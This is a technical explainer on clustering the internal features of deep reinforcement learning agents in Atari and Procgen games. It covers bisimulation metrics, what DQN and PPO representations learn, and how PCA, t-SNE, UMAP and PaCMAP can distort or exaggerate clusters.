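# Clustering the Internal Representations of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents

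## What a reinforcement learning agent computes and why its states are clustered

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. For each image it receives, the network computes a list of several hundred numbers before it outputs an action. Nobody designed these numbers, and they mean little to a person. Clustering sorts the lists into groups so that a researcher can study a handful of kinds of situation instead of a hundred thousand individual ones. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and places analyses of a network's internal features among the methods that explain an agent's behaviour as a whole, while other methods explain one stretch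 of play or one choice of action.

### The basic terms, in one game

Ninja is one of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents. A small figure jumps across narrow ledges, avoids bombs and tries to reach a mushroom at the end of the level.

The state is the whole situation in the game at one moment, including where the figure is, how fast it is falling and where the bombs are. The agent receives only part of this, as a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels (12,288 numbers) that shows a piece of the level. The picture is strictly an observation, but researchers who cluster features usually call it a "state" too. At each time step the agent picks one of 15 actions, such as moving right or jumping, and the game moves on to the next state and returns a reward, which is a single number. According to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally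 Generated Environments* (2023), touching the mushroom gives a reward of +10, however long the agent took, and everything else gives 0.

The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.99, a mushroom ten steps away adds about 9.0 to the return, and one a hundred steps away adds about 3.7. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action. The value of a state is the average return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from there. Suppose the figure stands before a wide gap that it clears four times in five, and that it reaches the mushroom ten steps later whenever it does. The value of that state is then 0.8 times 9.0, or about 7.2. The same state would have a lower value for an agent that clears the gap less often, because value depends on the policy as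 well as on the game.

### From image to action

The network has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder passes the picture through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. The numbers in a chosen hidden layer, usually the last one, are the features. The head uses the features to compute action probabilities, value estimates, or both. Researchers record the features because they contain all the information about the picture that the head can use.

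Two training methods are common in this field. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the return that would follow from taking each action, and training pushes each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted highest estimate for the next state. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, trains the action probabilities directly. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the value estimate predicted, and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

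Atari and Procgen agents usually have different encoders, too. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* and trained PPO on it with a fairly large convolutional network known as IMPALA. The smaller network that researchers often use for Atari games almost completely failed to train on Procgen. Comparing clusters from Atari and Procgen therefore usually means comparing two encoders as well.

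Neither DQN nor PPO contains an instruction to sort states into groups, but there is a reason to expect groups to form. The head is often a single layer of weights, which can produce the right output more easily if the encoder gives similar features to pictures that call for the same response. Similarity in pixels is a poor guide to which pictures those are. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) gives an example from the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. If the submarine surfaces with a diver aboard, it refills its air; without one, the player loses a life. Only a few pixels show whether a diver is aboard, so two nearly identical pictures can call for opposite decisions, and a good encoder has to give them different features.

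### Grouping the features

Zahavy and colleagues studied their Atari agents using 120,000 states with 512 features each, which form a table of about 61 million numbers. Two kinds of tool make a table this large readable.

K-means is the best-known clustering method. The user chooses the number of groups, say eight, and the method places eight centres among the data points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It always returns eight groups, even if the points form one even cloud, so its output is not evidence that the data contains clusters.

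Dimensionality reduction replaces the 512 numbers of each state with far fewer, often two, so that the states can be plotted. Most methods try to keep neighbours together, but some distortion is unavoidable, as in a flat map of the globe. Points that were close may end up apart, and distances on the plot may not match distances among the original features. Some researchers cluster the original features and use the plot only for display, while others cluster the reduced points, so the distortions affect the clusters.

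The practice dates back to 2015, when DQN's developers used t-SNE, a method for drawing such maps, to plot the network's last hidden layer for the game Space Invaders. They combined two hours of the agent's play with half an hour of a human's, and the dots from both fell into overlapping clusters. A year later, Zahavy and colleagues developed this kind of plot into a method of analysis and applied it to three Atari games. They coloured the dots by hand-extracted features, such as the player's position or the number of lives left, and used the patterns to interpret the agent's policy. They found these features very powerful but laborious to produce. They also built an automatic alternative, the semi-aggregated Markov decision process, a model that treats clusters as states and transitions between clusters as actions. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic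 Clustering* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, NeurIPS 2025) introduced the central method of recent work, a module added to the agent that reduces the dimensionality of its features and clusters them during training. The module is meant to avoid both the instability of t-SNE and the need for labelling by hand.

### Four games with random levels

Zhang and colleagues also moved from Atari games to Procgen, where a program generates the levels at random. Four of the Procgen games are relevant below.

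Ninja, the running example, is a platform game, and so is CoinRun, where the agent starts at the far left and must get past saws, enemies and chasms to collect a coin at the far right, which earns the reward. PyPI's *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the download page for the benchmark, describes the other two games. In Jumper, a bunny searches an open world for a carrot, so there is no fixed direction to run. In FruitBot, a robot gets positive rewards for collecting fruit and negative rewards for collecting other objects. It sometimes needs a key to open a gate, and it receives a large reward at the end of the level. FruitBot differs most from the other three because rewards arrive throughout the level and the agent is sorting objects at least as much as it is navigating.

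Random levels matter because of a weakness in the Atari evidence. An Atari game shows much the same scene every time, with the same colours and layout, so two moments that mean the same thing for the player tend to look the same too. If their features land in one cluster, nobody can tell whether the encoder grouped them by meaning or by appearance. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues list this among the limitations of earlier work. Researchers can still use Atari to test whether a network separates pictures that look alike but mean different things, as the Seaquest example shows. They can hardly use it to test whether a network groups together pictures that mean the same thing but look different.

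Procgen makes that second test possible. Two Ninja levels can differ in background, artwork and layout, so two pictures of a figure about to jump may share very few pixel values. If both fall into one cluster, appearance alone is a weak explanation, though it could still explain other clusters. Zhang and colleagues describe one Ninja cluster as "making small jumps" and another as "touching the mushroom". A mushroom is recognisable in any level, so a network that merely detected mushrooms would also produce the second cluster. The small jumps are better evidence that clusters reflect more than appearance, since no single object on the screen marks them.

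The levels used in training also affect how much an agent learns about the game in general. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in Atari, and the agents became competent at the first several. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Clusters from such an agent might well correspond to remembered places in particular levels. The number of levels matters too, even when their order is random. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) reports that agents needed to train on 500 to 1,000 levels before they could cope with new ones, and in some games on as many as 10,000 before they did equally well on new and familiar levels. Tests of generalisation usually use 500 training levels (200 at the easy setting), and Cobbe and colleagues still saw a lot of overfitting at 500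 in most games. So it is worth checking an agent's score on unseen levels before analysing its clusters.

### What "semantic" means here

Zhang and colleagues define semantic clustering in their abstract as a network's ability to group inputs by their "semantic similarity in the feature space". The definition does not specify what a state means or who decides. It also comes close to assuming the result, since the question was whether closeness among the features is related to meaning.

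The more recent definition groups states together if they elicit similar behaviour in comparable surroundings. The slides extend this to clusters of state sequences that reflect behaviours and persist across time. This definition is better, mainly because anyone can test a cluster against it by watching what the agent does next from each state, and the cluster fails if the agent does quite different things.

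Under the new definition, a state's meaning depends on the agent and its policy as well as the game. If a second agent handles the same ledge differently, or the first agent's policy changes during training, the correct grouping of states changes too.

Whether two states count as similar depends on which actions are considered. A bisimulation metric measures how far two states differ in behaviour, and the distance is small if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. It can be computed for only the actions a policy would choose or for every possible action. *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate LSRs* (2021) notes that a representation built on the policy's choices may draw fewer distinctions than are needed to predict rewards and next states in general. For example, two Ninja pictures might differ only in a bomb to the left, where the agent never goes. The two states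 may be the same for this agent, but they differ for someone who wants to predict what would happen if it turned left. Zhang and colleagues' phrase "elicit similar behaviour" refers to similarity under the policy.

The new definition depends heavily on the phrase "comparable surroundings". Without it, every state in which the agent moves right would have the same meaning. But there is no obvious way to measure whether surroundings are comparable across two random levels, and in practice a person judges by looking at the pictures. This brings back some of the human judgement that the definition seemed to remove.

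The head computes the action probabilities from the features, so two states with almost identical features will get almost identical probabilities, even if their images look different. If "behaviour" means only the next action, then similar behaviour within a tight cluster is mostly a consequence of how the head works. It would be more informative to find that the states share their next twenty actions in levels that look nothing like each other.

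### Three claims to keep apart

Inferring what an agent understands from a plot of its clustered states involves three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the features form groups. This is about distances, so researchers can test it without looking at any pictures. If it is true, there should be more states inside the groups than in the gaps between them, and repeating the analysis with other states or another random seed should give roughly the same groups.

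Another claim is that a person can state what the groups mean. Even a perfectly stable group can be hard to describe, and someone who has looked at only six pictures from a group may give it a neat label that may not fit the rest. A label supports the claim only if it fits states that its author had not seen when writing it, and other people agree that it fits.

The last is that the agent uses that meaning to act, and watching the agent is not enough to establish this. In CoinRun the coin is at the far right of the level, so a cluster that people label "close to the coin" may contain exactly the same pictures as one labelled "close to the right-hand end". The agent's behaviour in ordinary levels fits both labels equally well. To tell them apart, someone has to move the coin and see where the agent goes.

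## Choosing which layer and which states to record

A researcher first chooses a layer of the network and a set of game states, then runs the states through the network and records that layer's activations. Both choices affect which clusters appear. Most researchers use the last hidden layer, because similar activations there have a known effect on the agent's decisions.

### What closeness in the last hidden layer implies

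Suppose the head of a DQN is a single linear layer. For each action it has a list of weights, one per feature. To estimate the value of action a in state s, it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

Q(s, a) = w_a · h(s) + b_a

Here h(s) is the feature vector, w_a is the action's weight vector and b_a is the constant. The constant cancels when we compare two states, s and t, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives a limit:

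|Q(s, a) − Q(t, a)| ≤ ‖w_a‖ × ‖h(s) − h(t)‖

So the two estimates differ by at most the length of the action's weight vector times the distance between the features.

For example, a network might have only two features and compute the value of jumping with weights (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and no constant term. If state s has features (1, 2) and state t has features (1.3, 1.6), the states are 0.5 apart, so their values for jumping can differ by at most 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The actual values are 11 and 10.3, a difference of 0.7.

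An agent can take different actions in states with similar values. If waiting is worth 10.5 in both states, the agent jumps in s, where jumping is worth more than that, and waits in t, where it is worth less. A tight cluster can therefore contain states in which the agent acts differently when two actions have nearly equal values.

The converse of the bound fails. Jumping also has a value of 11 in a state u with features (3, 0.5), although u is five times as far from s as t is. The features of this tiny network can change in one direction without affecting the value. A DQN with 512 features and 18 actions, the most in any Atari game, has at least 494 such directions. The count is similar for PPO. Adding the same amount to every action's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if the heads are linear, at most 15 directions affect the probabilities of Procgen's 15 actions or the single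 value estimate.

Two clusters can lie far apart even though the agent treats them identically. Passing both cluster centres through the head tests for this and takes little compute. With a linear head, the output at a centre is exactly the average output of the cluster's members. If two centres give nearly the same outputs, the distance between them probably reflects something other than the agent's next decision.

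### What it can mean to treat two states alike

Reinforcement learning theory has several definitions of when two states are interchangeable, and each gives a rule for merging states. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises five from their earlier work. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of a game with states, actions and rewards.)

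The strictest of the five rules, exact bisimulation, merges two states only if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of merged states. The second merges states in which each action has the same value under every policy. The third requires each action to have the same value only when the best possible play follows. The fourth requires the same best action with the same value, and the loosest requires only a shared best action.

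In their example, an agent walks to a goal in a small grid world. The state also includes a colour and a counter, and the agent can waste a move by raising either. The penalty for raising the counter is fixed, but the penalty for raising the colour grows with the colour's current value. A rule based on action values therefore has to keep the colour. A rule based on the best action and its value drops the colour and keeps the agent's position. A rule based only on the best action needs just the agent's horizontal position. The same two states can be alike under one rule and different under another, and a cluster of states with the same best action may mix states close to the goal with states far from it.

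Exact rules would merge very little in a game like Ninja, where no two situations match perfectly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, raise this objection in general and study rules that merge states whose values, or whose rewards and transitions, are merely close. The bisimulation metric mentioned earlier goes a step further and replaces the yes-or-no rule with a distance:

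d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ c_R × |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T × K(s, a; t, a) ]

R is the immediate reward, and the constants c_R and c_T set the weights of rewards and later states. K is the Kantorovich distance between the two probability distributions over next states, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. K depends on d, so a program starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

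For example, in a corridor where the only action is moving right, state A is one step from a reward of 1 and state B is two steps away. After the reward, the game stays in an end state that gives no reward. With c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9, the distance between A and the end state is 0.1, because their immediate rewards differ by 1 and both lead to the end state. A and B also differ by 1 in immediate reward, and their next states, the end state and A, are 0.1 apart, so the distance between A and B is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Two copies of B that differ only in their wallpaper would have a distance of 0.

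### How close a DQN comes to the ideal

Albers, Suau de Castro and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, compared this ideal with what DQNs learn. They correlated the bisimulation distance between every pair of states with the distance between the states' hidden-layer activations. A correlation of 1 would mean distances among the features are exactly proportional to differences in behaviour. Their main test was a 3-by-3 grid in which the agent moves forward or turns and earns a reward at the centre. Each observation also included a number with five possible values that had no effect on the game.

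The features went through three overlapping phases. Early on, the network separated states with an immediate reward from all the others, then states one step further from the reward, and so on. Meanwhile, the correlation with the bisimulation metric rose but never reached 1. The features then increasingly grouped states by their action values. The correlation with action values ended near 1, while the correlation with bisimulation fell. So it matters when in training the features are recorded, and clusters from a finished DQN are likely to reflect value more than bisimulation similarity.

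Network size and input format also affected the result. Larger hidden layers came less close to the ideal during training, apparently because they could fit the right values without grouping equivalent states. The network was also worse at filtering out the useless number when it was given as a raw 0 to 4 than when Albers and colleagues scaled it to between 0 and 1. With ten hidden units and the raw format, the final correlation with bisimulation was only 0.11. An extra training loss that pushed the features towards the ideal raised the correlation to 0.98. An ordinary DQN can evidently keep traces of an irrelevant input in its features, and a clustering method can pick them up. The background art in Procgen is an obvious candidate for such an input. The games were tiny, though, and the researchers leave more complex observations to future work.

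### Clustering by action and by goal

Image classifiers offer a much more orderly picture. Late in training, the features of all images in a class bunch tightly around the class average, and the averages spread out at equal angles from one another. This is known as neural collapse. Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, looked for the same pattern in networks that control things. Their main measure compares the spread within two classes to the distance between them:

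CDNV = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2 × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

The name stands for class-distance normalized variance. μ₁ and μ₂ are the class averages, and σ² is, in effect, the mean squared distance of a class's members from their average. If both variances are 1, the ratio is 0.01 when the averages are 10 apart and 1 when they are 1 apart. Qi and colleagues averaged the ratio over all pairs of classes and tracked this average during training.

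The first experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires one of three engines or none. A PPO agent supplied 500 demonstrations, and a second network learned to copy them from images. When that network's features were grouped by action, the ratio fell to nearly zero. This is not very surprising, because predicting which of four actions the PPO agent took is a classification task.

Their other two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block to a target and stacking one block on another, require continuous movements, so there are no ready-made classes. The researchers first ran k-means on the expert's movements in the pushing task and used the five groups as labels. The ratio rose during training, so the features were not clustering by those groups. They then labelled each image by the target's pose relative to the block, using only three signs (left or right, up or down, clockwise or anticlockwise),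 which gives eight classes. With these labels the ratio fell steadily in both tasks. The features apparently reflected what remained to be done to the block more than the current movement. With 64 or 216 finer classes in the pushing task, the effect was weaker but still present, and the ratio sometimes rose again later in training.

A falling ratio still does not prove that there are gaps between the classes. If points are spread evenly through a cube, and the cube is divided into eight smaller cubes that each count as a class, the mean ratio is about 0.17 even though no gaps separate the classes. Only values far below that are evidence of separate groups. Because the classes are chosen in advance, researchers can use the measure to test a proposed grouping but not to discover one.

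### Agents trained by reward

Qi and colleagues analysed only networks that learned by imitation, leaving reinforcement learning to future work. Two later studies examined it.

*Imitate Optimal Policy* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied policy-gradient agents, the family to which PPO belongs. In a grid with 12 states, the features of states with the same best action collapsed onto one point per action, and the four points were spread evenly, like the corners of a tetrahedron. But the experiment was designed to provide ideal conditions: the agent visited every state, each action was best in equally many states, and all states came up equally often. The pattern also appeared in a car-racing game, but not in Breakout or Pong. The Breakout and Pong results are weaker evidence about features, because the paper showed the weights of the head for those games and not the average features.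 Still, these results give little reason to expect one neat cluster per action in a game where some actions are rarely needed.

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) compared DQN and PPO directly in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. They trained both methods on images of a maze with six left-or-right choices, using networks that differed only in their heads. They then subtracted the average feature vector from each state's features and compared pairs of states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.

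The pairs of interest were states that shared a best action and states that were equivalent under a symmetry of the maze, which may also swap the actions. For example, in a 2-by-2 grid with the goal at the top right, the agent must go right from the top left and up from the bottom right. Swapping "right" and "up" makes these two states equivalent, but bisimulation treats them as different because it compares each action only with itself.

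DQN gave similar features to equivalent states, and PPO gave similar features to states with the same best action. PPO's result is not a by-product of equivalence, because only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also equivalent. Of all pairs, 30% shared a best action and 2.4% were equivalent. The difference between DQN and PPO might still have come from their training data, since DQN learns from stored experience and PPO learns only from fresh play. To rule this out, Halvagal and colleagues trained SARSA, which estimates values as DQN does but learns from fresh play, on a smaller maze and found that its features resembled DQN's.

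The DQN experiment cannot show whether DQN learns the maze's symmetry or groups states by value, because, as the researchers acknowledge, the symmetry coincides with the structure of the value function. Work by Albers and colleagues makes grouping by value the more likely explanation. The results were also less clear in other games. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, both methods gave similar features to states with the same action, and in Pong, symmetry had only a slight effect on DQN.

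Zahavy and colleagues clustered DQN features from Atari, while Zhang and colleagues clustered PPO features from Procgen. The two sets of clusters may therefore differ because of the training method as well as the games and encoders. PPO clusters are more likely to correspond to what the agent is about to do, so descriptions such as "prepares to jump to a higher ledge" suit them.

Features that follow value may also lie along a line instead of forming separate clusters. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof by Ma and colleagues that when a network learns classes with a natural order, the class averages fall along a line. If a DQN similarly arranges states by closeness to reward, k-means will cut a continuous line into pieces with largely arbitrary borders.

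### An early layer or a late one

In lecture slides on state abstraction, Hanna treats the first k layers of a network, for any k, as a rule for merging states, so each layer has its own grouping. Early layers retain more of the input image, so clusters there may group Ninja states by background. Clustering the action scores at the network's output would group states with similar action preferences in any agent, whether or not states were organised in earlier layers.

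A pattern can appear in some layers and not in others. In the Pong agent trained with PPO, Halvagal and colleagues found that states with the same action had more similar features only near the end of the network, most clearly in the part that outputs actions. A researcher who recorded only an early layer would have missed this. It makes sense to save the last hidden layer and at least one earlier layer for the same states. A cluster found in both layers is more likely to reflect how the states look than one found only in the later layer.

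Some architectures can also mislead researchers about which features to record. Some PPO agents, such as those in the CartPole experiment, have entirely separate networks for the policy and the value estimate, so they have two last hidden layers. The policy network's layer is the one to record for questions about behaviour. The network of Zhang and colleagues adds each state's cluster number to every one of that state's features before they reach the head. The features to analyse are those from before this step, since features recorded afterwards would fall into clusters partly because of the added numbers.

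### Agents with memory

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, the recurrent state, from one time step to the next. An agent with such a network can respond differently to two identical pictures, for example because a bomb left the screen a moment earlier in one case. If the researcher records only the encoder's output for the current picture, this distinction is lost. Recording the recurrent state keeps it, but may also produce clusters that reflect how long the level has been running. Plotting each cluster's time steps is a quick way to detect this.

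Halvagal and colleagues say their method assumes one state per observation and would need to be extended for recurrent agents. A recurrent agent's state also depends on earlier observations, so the researcher should save it while the agent plays. Feeding in shuffled observations afterwards would give the network a false history. Agents that receive several recent frames at once have a milder version of this problem, and the researcher has to keep those frames together when recording.

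### Scale, constant units and duplicates

Distances depend on the scale of each feature. If one feature ranges from 0 to 50 and the others from 0 to 1, k-means will mostly sort states by that one feature. This split may be unrelated to behaviour if the head gives the feature a weight near zero.

The usual remedy is to divide every feature by its standard deviation. To keep the bound on action values valid, one must then multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation. Standardising can also create clusters, because a unit with a standard deviation of 0.001 has its fluctuations magnified a thousandfold and counts as much as any other. A unit that never varies causes a division by zero.

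Cosine similarity can make different states look almost identical when a unit has a large, constant activation. For example, the feature vectors (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but subtracting their average from each vector changes it to −1. This is why Halvagal and colleagues centred their features before comparing them.

Constant units are common enough to check for. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) reports that PPO, often considered the more stable method, still develops dormant neurons and collapsing representations in long training. Removing units that never vary is harmless. Duplicates are harder to judge. Ten copies of one feature multiply its contribution to the squared distance by ten, which may turn a minor distinction into a cluster boundary. But the head also receives all ten copies, so the distinction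 may matter to the agent. Clustering with and without the extra copies shows how much they affect the result.

### Which states to collect

To make their CoinRun plots, Zhang and colleagues run a trained agent in 64 copies of the game at once for 500 steps each. At every step, the agent has a 20% chance of taking a random action and otherwise follows its policy. They keep each state with 80% probability, which gives about 64 × 500 × 0.8 = 25,600 states, consistent with the roughly 25,000 they report.

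Random actions add variety to the recorded states. An agent that plays well repeats itself, and a recording of its normal play might contain no state in which it stands too close to an edge. A cluster for "about to fall" would then be missing even if the network has features for it. But random actions also produce situations that the agent would rarely get into otherwise, and clusters of these may be of little use for understanding its normal play. Random actions also interrupt sequences of the agent's own choices. If 20% of actions are random, the chance that ten steps in a row contain none is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Measuring how long the agent stays in a cluster therefore requires a second recording without random actions.

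The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because consecutive pictures are nearly the same, and dropping one state in five hardly changes that. If an episode lasts 100 steps, the whole sample comes from about 320 episodes. If five of the 64 agents get stuck against a wall for all 500 steps, they contribute about 2,000 very similar states. With eight clusters, the average cluster has only 3,200 states, so being stuck could easily be counted as one of the agent's eight "skills".

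Rare events have the opposite problem. If the agent hits a saw in one episode out of 50, the sample contains about six accidents. If each accident gives ten pictures and 80% are kept, accidents make up about 50 of the 25,600 states. K-means with eight centres will almost certainly merge these states into a neighbouring cluster. Deliberately collecting more accidents would make them show up as a separate cluster, but the cluster sizes would then no longer show how the agent spends its time.

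The agent should be good at the game. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that clusters become ambiguous when the policy is far from optimal. But the agent need not be at its peak. In the maze, Halvagal and colleagues saw the characteristic groupings of both DQN and PPO emerge before performance peaked.

Researchers can easily save a few labels with each state: the level, the episode, the time step, the action, whether that action was random, and the training checkpoint. They can then use these labels to check whether a cluster comes from a single level or a single stuck agent. The labels describe only the sampled states, so studying other states requires separate experiments.

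## Reducing and clustering the features of a finished agent

Post hoc clustering needs no further training. The researcher starts with a table of recorded features, which has one row per state and one column per feature, usually reduces it to fewer columns, and then groups the rows. The reduction can determine which groups appear, so it helps to know what each of the four common methods keeps and loses.

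### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the feature vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A state's position along each direction, or component, is a weighted sum of its features. Keeping the first 50 components reduces each state from 512 numbers to 50.

Leaving components out of a PCA plot can shorten the distance between two states but never lengthen it. States that are far apart on the plot are therefore at least that far apart in the original features, but states that overlap may still differ a lot along an omitted component. The share of variance kept shows how much is lost on average, because components that keep 99% of the variance also keep 99% of the average squared distance between states.

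Two components often keep much less of the variance. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich et al., 2025) compared six methods on several datasets. The first two components held about 49% of the variance in two sets of cells, but less than 7% in a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. PCA is therefore often more useful as a first reduction to between 10 and 100 dimensions than as a two-dimensional map. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers widely use PCA plots to look for clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP suit that task better.

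### t-SNE

t-SNE gives up on preserving distances in general and tries to keep neighbours together. It first turns the distances from each state i into similarities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

Here x_i is the feature vector of state i, and the sum runs over all other states k. The similarities from one state add up to 1, and nearby states get nearly all of the total. σ_i sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each state should have, and the algorithm adjusts σ_i for each state to match it. A state that divides its similarity equally among 30 others has a perplexity of exactly 30. Because σ_i is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, the map loses most of the information about how dense each region was.

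The algorithm then averages the two directions, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n states, and defines a similarity for positions y on the map:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_k≠l (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

This function falls off more slowly than the exponential, which gives moderately different states room to spread out. Finally, t-SNE moves the points around to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

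KL = Σ p_ij × log(p_ij / q_ij)

If two neighbours end up far apart on the map, p_ij is much larger than q_ij and the pair adds a large term. If two states are not neighbours, p_ij is almost zero, so their term is also almost zero wherever they lie on the map. Such pairs affect the map only because all the q values must add up to 1, which pushes points apart in general.

Points close together on a t-SNE map were usually close together in the original feature space. The sizes of the clusters, their relative positions and the gaps between them are poor guides to the original distances. The algorithm also stops at a local minimum, so a different starting arrangement can produce a different map.

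### UMAP and PaCMAP

Like t-SNE, UMAP builds its map from each state's nearest neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues explain that in both methods neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other, but UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are tighter. The number of neighbours plays the same role as perplexity in t-SNE. If two states are close on the map, that is some evidence that their features are similar, but the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are not evidence of sizes or distances among the features.

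Tests in *ScaleMAP* (2026) show how UMAP can distort the sizes of clusters and the connections between them. UMAP drew three round clouds at the same size, although they had different spreads and the same number of points. It drew X shapes of equal extent at sizes proportional to their numbers of points. A large island on a UMAP map may therefore contain many nearly identical states, such as those from an agent stuck against a wall. UMAP also considerably shortened a thin bridge of points between two clouds. In an agent's recording, bridges like this could be transitions from one kind of situation to another.

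PaCMAP tries to keep the large-scale layout as well as the neighbours. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, give its loss, in which d is the squared distance between two points on the map:

Loss = w_NB × Σ d/(10 + d) + w_MN × Σ d/(10,000 + d) + w_FP × Σ 1/(1 + d)

The first sum covers pairs of near neighbours and pulls them together. The second covers "mid-near" pairs. For each state, the algorithm samples six others and pairs the state with the second closest of them. The third sum covers pairs that are not neighbours and pushes them apart. The weights follow a fixed schedule during the run.

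The first term flattens out quickly as d grows. For a neighbour pair, it is 0.5 at d = 10, 0.9 at d = 90 and 0.99 at d = 990. Moving a widely separated pair slightly closer therefore barely reduces the loss, and a neighbourhood that has been split can stay split. The rough arrangement of large groups on a PaCMAP map is worth checking against the features, but the gaps between them can't be read as distances in feature space.

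Unlike PCA, these three methods do not produce a formula for placing a new state on an existing map. The FDR network of Zhang and colleagues can place new states because it learns a mapping from features to two dimensions.

### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Earlier theory showed that t-SNE displays well-separated clusters when the data contains them. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a map with perfectly separated clusters can also come from data with almost no separation. This second result matters more to someone looking at a finished map.

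In the proof, adding the same constant C to every squared distance between states multiplies each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The similarities therefore stay the same, and so do the maps that t-SNE can produce.

For example, suppose the states form two large groups, with a distance of 1 between members of the same group and 3 between members of different groups. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 to each gives 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4. The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a state's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score falls from 0.67 to 0.04, yet both datasets have exactly the same t-SNE maps.

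The general theorem covers any dataset and any division of it into groups of at least two points. For every factor ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose average silhouette score is ε times the original's and whose t-SNE maps are the same at every perplexity. Bergam and colleagues built an impostor from real measurements of 2,638 cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original's. UMAP also produced similar clusters for both datasets, but in different positions. Applying PCA first, as many researchers do, makes the cancellation inexact, but datasets with very different separation still produced similar maps in tests on simulated data.

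The impostors keep the order of the distances, so each state's nearest neighbour stays the same. In these cases t-SNE exaggerates a slight grouping that already exists. The cancellation can even help, because independent noise in many features adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE filters it out. But the map cannot show how strong the grouping is, so the researcher has to measure that by computing the silhouette score from the original features.

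### Torn clouds and hidden accidents

Other distortions affect individual states. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, ran t-SNE on two overlapping clouds of points, then moved an extra point in a straight line from one cloud's centre to the other's. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its best position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. A Ninja state halfway between running and preparing to jump could likewise appear to belong firmly to one group.

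The same thing happened with the features of a trained image classifier, where images that were ambiguous to the classifier appeared in neat, separate clusters. When Liu and colleagues added photographs of textures, a kind of image the classifier had not been trained on, t-SNE placed some of them in the clusters for deer, trucks and cars.

Too low a perplexity breaks even a uniform cloud into small false clusters. Liu and colleagues score each point by how sensitive its map position is to tiny changes in its features. They recommend a perplexity near the value at which the highest scores stop falling steeply. Scoring 5,000 points took them 16 seconds on a laptop. The time grows with the square of the number of points, so the 25,600 CoinRun states would take about seven minutes.

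As a simpler safeguard, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares UMAP maps with neighbour settings from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismisses any pattern that does not appear in all of them. This test is strict, since a small but real group may well disappear at the highest settings. Repeating UMAP at the same setting is also useful because an artefact can appear in one run and not in the next, as *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) illustrates.

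Rare states are especially easy to lose in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA separated most of the frauds from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together. Each point's similarities add up to 1 however remote the point is, so t-SNE has to place even an extreme outlier fairly close to some other point. An agent's few collisions with a saw could disappear in the same way, so a PCA plot is worth checking too.

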